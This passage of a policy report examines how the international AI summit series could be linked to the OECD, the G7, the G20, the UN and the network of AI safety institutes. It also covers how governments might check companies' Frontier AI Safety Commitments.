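Before their merger, GPAI and the OECD fell somewhere between the two. They did similar work for many of the same governments, which wasted money and experts' time, but they did not issue conflicting rules. A merger can end that sort of duplication, but conflicting texts are harder to fix because some signatories usually prefer the looser one.

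If WAICO trains officials and shares software, it will overlap with GPAI and the UN harmlessly. If it writes its own standards for testing or governing AI, conflict will appear first in countries with obligations on both sides. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and have signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia has signed both that agreement and the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a human rights treaty that the EU ratified in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

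## Proposals for linking the summits to existing forums

AI bodies interfere with each other least when they do different jobs, so the summits need a distinct role and an agreed way to pass other work to existing forums. The most detailed plan for this is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo that Velasco and colleagues published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, several researchers from Chinese institutes and two Google DeepMind employees. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

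### The Oxford memo

The memo mainly recommended that the summits concentrate on governing advanced AI, because no other forum is dedicated to it. France was about to broaden the agenda in Paris, with workstreams on subjects such as jobs and culture. To keep the focus without excluding most countries, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing each summit into two tracks.

Track 1 would deal with the cross-border risks of advanced AI and making national rules compatible. A core group of leading AI countries would run it and set its agenda, and the main AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover how advanced AI could serve the public. The host would choose its topics. Any political declaration should mainly concern Track 1.

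The first two summits, at Bletchley and Seoul, already worked a little like this, with ministers from all the participating countries meeting on one day and a smaller group of leaders on the other. The memo's core group would be larger than that group of leaders and would include China. Velasco and colleagues cite David Victor's 2006 paper on climate cooperation to explain why a universal summit might struggle to agree.

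The other recommendations are about continuity. Core countries would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, with regions taking turns. The hosts would plan together as a troika and follow a multi-year roadmap, which a committee of core countries would update with expert advice. Each host would still have the final say over what its summit produced.

Under the memo's preferred option, a small team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and the host would add its own staff. A fully independent secretariat would take longer to negotiate and cost more. The memo adds that governments might distrust a secretariat inside an organisation they don't belong to, as China might if the OECD hosted it. Velasco and colleagues point out that countries usually create an organisation first and let its staff convene the summits, whereas with AI the summits would come before the organisation.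 That is possible, since the Clean Energy Ministerial met for six years before its members chose the IEA to host a secretariat.

Between the yearly summits, the core group would hold a technical meeting to review progress on earlier promises and discuss an interim scientific report. The organisers would also stay in regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes, for example to coordinate dates and share information.

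Under the hosting rule, only core countries could bid. Switzerland is not among the 16 members that the memo suggests, so it could not have offered to host in 2027. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues, because they make it easier for all the major AI powers to attend.

### What governments had adopted by 2026

*One Year Later*, a July 2026 update by Velasco and colleagues, welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi and the naming of hosts through 2028. But the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat, which the update said limited its long-term effect on policy. It again called for two tracks, more durable staffing, joint agenda planning and technical meetings.

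| Subject | What the memo proposed | What had happened by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A core group on advanced AI and a wider second track | Hosts still decided whom to invite, with no core group |
| Choice of host | A vote on bids two years ahead | Switzerland and the UAE volunteered |
| Staff | A small team kept on for several summits | Each host used its own officials |
| Cooperation between hosts | A formal troika | Informal help, such as India's to Switzerland |
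| Agenda | A roadmap covering several years | Each host chose its own theme |
| Meetings | Yearly summits with a technical meeting between them | Longer gaps, with open preparatory events planned |
| Contact with the UN | Regular, with coordinated dates | Switzerland announced its plans at the ITU's AI for Good |

Governments have mostly adopted the parts of these proposals that require few resources and don't require anyone to give up control. The hosts have alternated between Europe and Asia since the start, though no rule requires it. Japan has expressed interest in a future summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

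The lack of technical meetings matters more now than it did in January 2025, because the summits are getting further apart. Seoul followed Bletchley after less than seven months, but there will be 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva. Switzerland is planning a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, which OFCOM describes as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These could help shape the agenda, but they are a poor substitute for a closed meeting of officials who have to report on what they promised.

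### Velasco's case for a narrow summit

Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, made a related argument in *The AI Summit Series*, a solo paper written before the Paris summit. Velasco argued that presidents and chief executives have limited time and are already invited to the G7, the G20, Davos, AI for Good and several other events, so they will skip a summit whose purpose is unclear. If the agenda is broad, those who do come will either spread their attention thinly or neglect some of the subjects. Hosts with less money would find it especially hard to continue everything that earlier summits had begun.

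Velasco wanted the summits to have three distinguishing features: a focus mainly on advanced AI, a real role for companies and civil society, and an agenda closely tied to the work of the AI safety institutes. A plan for the next three to five years would guide the hosts, and working groups would continue from one summit to the next.

The prediction about attendance has not come true so far. Paris and New Delhi had much broader agendas than Bletchley and attracted far more countries, including many heads of government. Velasco was more accurate about progress, since the Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds disappeared as the agenda grew.

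Velasco suggested giving each category of participant, including companies, equal representation on planning committees, while governments kept the final decision. The article claims that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments could not have come from a state-focused forum such as the G7 or the G20. That now looks too strong, because the G7 had already written a code for the same developers and its leaders met AI executives in Evian. But the G7 would have had more trouble getting China's Zhipu.ai to sign. Letting companies help plan a summit that is supposed to examine their conduct also carries a risk.

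The third feature would benefit both sides. The institutes would give ministers technical advice, and the summits would help the institutes agree on common tests, a shared research agenda and rules for exchanging data. Later they might prepare a joint response to emerging risks.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, governments announced plans for what became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK Government's *Efforts to share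 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network still does work that a safety summit could use, although its new name leaves out "safety". In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to decide what a test is for, make results comparable, get a model to show its full abilities, and keep proper records. Canada's institute added an article arguing that testers should publish as much as possible, except for details that could help someone make a weapon or let developers prepare their models for the test. The network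 plans to work next on testing AI agents.

The network is the most obvious candidate to do the summits' technical work. Its members employ people who test advanced models, and they meet more often than the summits are held. Their meetings could also serve as the technical sessions that the Oxford memo recommended. The United States founded the network and still belongs to it, so its government would find it hard to object to the network as a new international body.

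Membership is the first obstacle. China, India and the UAE are not members of the network, although India hosted the last summit and the UAE will host in 2028. The Oxford memo warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded and less willing to take part. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had compared the network with the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the scientific report on advanced AI. It called the network a logical successor to the British-led effort but worried about the network's institutional uncertainties. It considered the OECD more experienced with such work but somewhat exclusive, and the science council less politically contentious but less well funded.

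The institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason not to criticise those companies' current models in public. CAISI has agreements to test models before release with five of the Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a separate scheme under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury and two security agencies are in charge of the scheme, and that its connection to CAISI's testing is unclear.

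The network could therefore advise the summits on methods without much difficulty. Asking it to judge named companies would be a much bigger step. The summits would also need to invite Chinese and Indian experts to the technical sessions, even if their governments did not join.

### Who is missing from each forum

The Oxford memo suggests a core group of 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows how many of them a summit would reach through each forum. It counts the EU only in the G20 figure, although the EU also takes part in the work of the G7 and the OECD.

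| Forum | Members of the core group | Countries missing |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | 12 | Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, UAE |
| OECD | 11 | China, India, Singapore, UAE |
| G7 | 7 | Australia, China, India, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, UAE |

The G20 and the OECD lack very different countries, although the two look almost equal. The G20 lacks Spain and the Netherlands, but the EU partly represents them there. The OECD lacks China, which no other member represents. The UAE, the 2028 host, belongs to none of the three forums, so a non-member would host that year's summit whichever forum the series was attached to.

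Some less obvious bodies include more of the group. If the EU is counted, the Global Partnership on AI has 14 of the 16, all except China and the UAE. The Financial Stability Board lacks only the UAE, but its members are financial authorities. All 15 countries in the group belong to the UN.

The core group's membership is open to challenge. It includes no country from Africa or Latin America. If the only criterion were the ability to build the most advanced models, a group of two countries would cover most of the field. The memo's other criteria, such as expert talent and national regulation, admit more countries but also give those left out more grounds to object.

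### Checking the companies' safety commitments

The summits could link to other forums by meeting alongside the G7 or the G20, placing a secretariat in the OECD or the UN, giving tasks to permanent bodies, or staying separate with agreed links. A good test of each option is whether it would help governments check that companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The work has three parts. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether each company has published a safety framework. Judging whether the frameworks contain usable thresholds and say what the company will do when a model reaches them takes expertise. Checking whether each company follows its framework takes information from inside the company.

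Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders could see little of how AI developers manage risk beyond what the companies choose to publish. They suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to institutions and evaluators.

### Meeting beside the G7 or the G20

If an AI summit were held alongside a G7 or G20 summit, leaders could stay another day and the same sherpas could negotiate both texts. Britain and South Korea will hold the next two G20 presidencies, so the organisers would be sympathetic. But Switzerland has already fixed the dates of its AI summit, and the UAE is unlikely to welcome moving its 2028 summit to a G20 meeting in Korea. China would object to a link with the G7, and the many countries outside the G20 would again be guests.

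The precedents for holding meetings alongside other forums suit officials better than leaders. The nuclear security contact group meets alongside the IAEA's annual conference, and ministers from the Global Partnership on AI met during the New Delhi summit. The AI summits could similarly hold a technical meeting alongside a meeting of G20 digital ministers during the British presidency of the G20.

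Such a meeting could put pressure on companies that signed the commitments but have not published their frameworks. Most of the original signatories are based in G20 countries, and few ministers would want their own countries' companies named at the meeting. But any member could keep those names out of the official text, and no one would be responsible for reviewing the frameworks after the meeting ended.

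### A secretariat at the OECD or the UN

Permanent staff could keep the list of promises, brief each new host and ask governments and companies what they had done to fulfil them. A few officials on loan would also cost much less than a new international body. The Clean Energy Ministerial is the best precedent, because China supported placing the ministerial's secretariat at the International Energy Agency even though China was not a full member of the agency.

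China might be more wary of the OECD in a field where it competes directly with the United States. India would probably object less, since it already works with OECD staff as an equal member of the Global Partnership on AI. A UN secretariat would solve the membership problem, but the United States would almost certainly oppose it. Whichever organisation took the job, its agreement with the summits should renew automatically, so that the series would not face a deadline like the one that forced the Global Partnership on AI to merge.

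OECD staff could handle the first part of the company checks immediately, because they already collect reports on the G7's Hiroshima code and ask about thresholds. They would need new instructions to go further, because the OECD does not assess what companies write. It is also unclear whether Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, would qualify to report. UN staff could write to it without that difficulty, but more than half of the original signatories are American, and Washington would be unlikely to accept UN officials assessing those companies.

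### Giving tasks to permanent bodies

A summit could divide its work among several organisations, asking the OECD to collect company reports, the institutes' network to advise on testing, the UN's scientific panel to review evidence and the FSB to deal with attacks on banks. Each would continue even if the summits stopped.

The nuclear summits sent requests to five bodies, and their experience suggests that requests should be specific and close to what each body's staff already hope to do. Countries outside the summit may also resent its requests. Russia, which objected to the nuclear handover, did not attend the Bletchley summit and could raise the same complaint at the UN. The Financial Stability Board is a more encouraging example, but its members were able to write its recommendations into their own rules.

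Different bodies would handle the three parts of the company checks. The OECD would collect the frameworks, and the institutes' network would judge whether the thresholds were precise enough for an outsider to test. Neither could inspect a company, so regulators would handle the third part where the law gives them the power. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Velasco and colleagues say builds on the summits' commitments, and California's SB 53 requires public reporting on certain risks. Companies based elsewhere might escape this last check, but governments would at least know which ones.

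### Staying separate, with agreed links

Switzerland seems to prefer this approach. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026), a senior Swiss official, promised to build on work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN instead of duplicating it. He compared AI to engines, which no single institution governs. Thousands of technical, legal and social norms apply to engines, and the rules for aircraft are more uniform worldwide than those for cars. According to the Global Network Initiative, however, his colleagues were considering how to institutionalise the summit series and ensure continuity for its results.

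Without a permanent summit organisation, hosts would keep their freedom, and neither the United States nor China would have to accept a new authority. Few governments would object, so most critics would be people who want more follow-up. The International AI Safety Report is some evidence against their view, since it has served three summits in a row without belonging to such an organisation. But the arrangement could lapse, as the Major Economies Forum did when its American convener lost interest.

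Velasco lists three ways to link the summits to other bodies: inviting them to attend, forming official partnerships with them, and consulting them when planning the agenda. Hosts already invite other bodies, but this commits nobody to anything. A short written agreement between Switzerland and the OECD on who sends which information to whom, and by what date, would be more useful.

Outside groups would do most of the checking on whether companies keep their promises. In early 2026 the Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* promised to track progress on the commitments from every summit and to discuss the results around UN meetings. Large technology companies helped to found this non-profit, so governments may want a second opinion. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* could give any such group context, as it surveys how companies and governments manage AI risks.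 Outside trackers can cover the first part of the work and some of the second, but they have no right to see internal documents, and they need a host willing to show its guests uncomfortable results.

For this task, the last two routes work best together. The OECD would collect the frameworks once a year, the network would comment on the thresholds, and the summit would set aside a session for companies to respond. Because these bodies already exist and their advice would be voluntary, American consent should be easier to get. The first difficulty would be persuading the companies, since most of the original signatories have never filed a Hiroshima report. Geneva would be a good place to ask them because they will want to be there anyway.

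### Is there enough safety work left to preserve?

Some critics think the summits have moved too far from their original purpose to be worth the trouble. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accused the Paris summit of turning to "boosterism" when it should have faced the dangers of more general AI. The New Delhi text then left out the words "safety" and "risk". A secretariat for the summits in their current form might spend most of its time on AI commons and charters.

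There is good reason to settle the summits' scope before hiring permanent staff. Officials work on whatever governments give them, and a broad programme becomes harder to cut once people have jobs in it. The theme of Switzerland's summit is still much wider than Bletchley's, and there is no sign yet of agreement on a separate track for advanced AI.

The objection does not apply to the company commitments, the scientific report or the institutes' testing, which governments can protect without giving the whole series a permanent home. Anyone who expects the summits to keep drifting has particular reason to want the safety work handed to other bodies, where it would not depend on the next host's theme.

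### Would more structure drive leaders away?

The other worry is that leaders come because the summits are unusual, and would lose interest if they became routine. Velasco and colleagues take this seriously. Hosts put effort into an event they can shape to their own priorities, and their negotiators use the publicity to get promises from other governments and companies. Too many fixed rules could weaken both incentives.

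The Global Partnership on AI had far more structure than the Bletchley summit and attracted less attention, which seems to support the view that structure puts leaders off. But its narrow mandate may have put them off more. The G20 has had a fixed membership and an orderly succession of hosts for years, and most of its leaders still attend.

Leaders probably value the chance to host and to announce something most. They could still do both if a small team kept records in the background, and under the Oxford memo's proposal, each host would decide what its own summit produced. Follow-up is harder to make attractive, because a president who has just announced a new partnership may not want to read out which of last year's promises failed. It would be safer to leave this to officials, who could review the promises at a technical meeting a few months earlier and publish the results before the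 leaders arrived.
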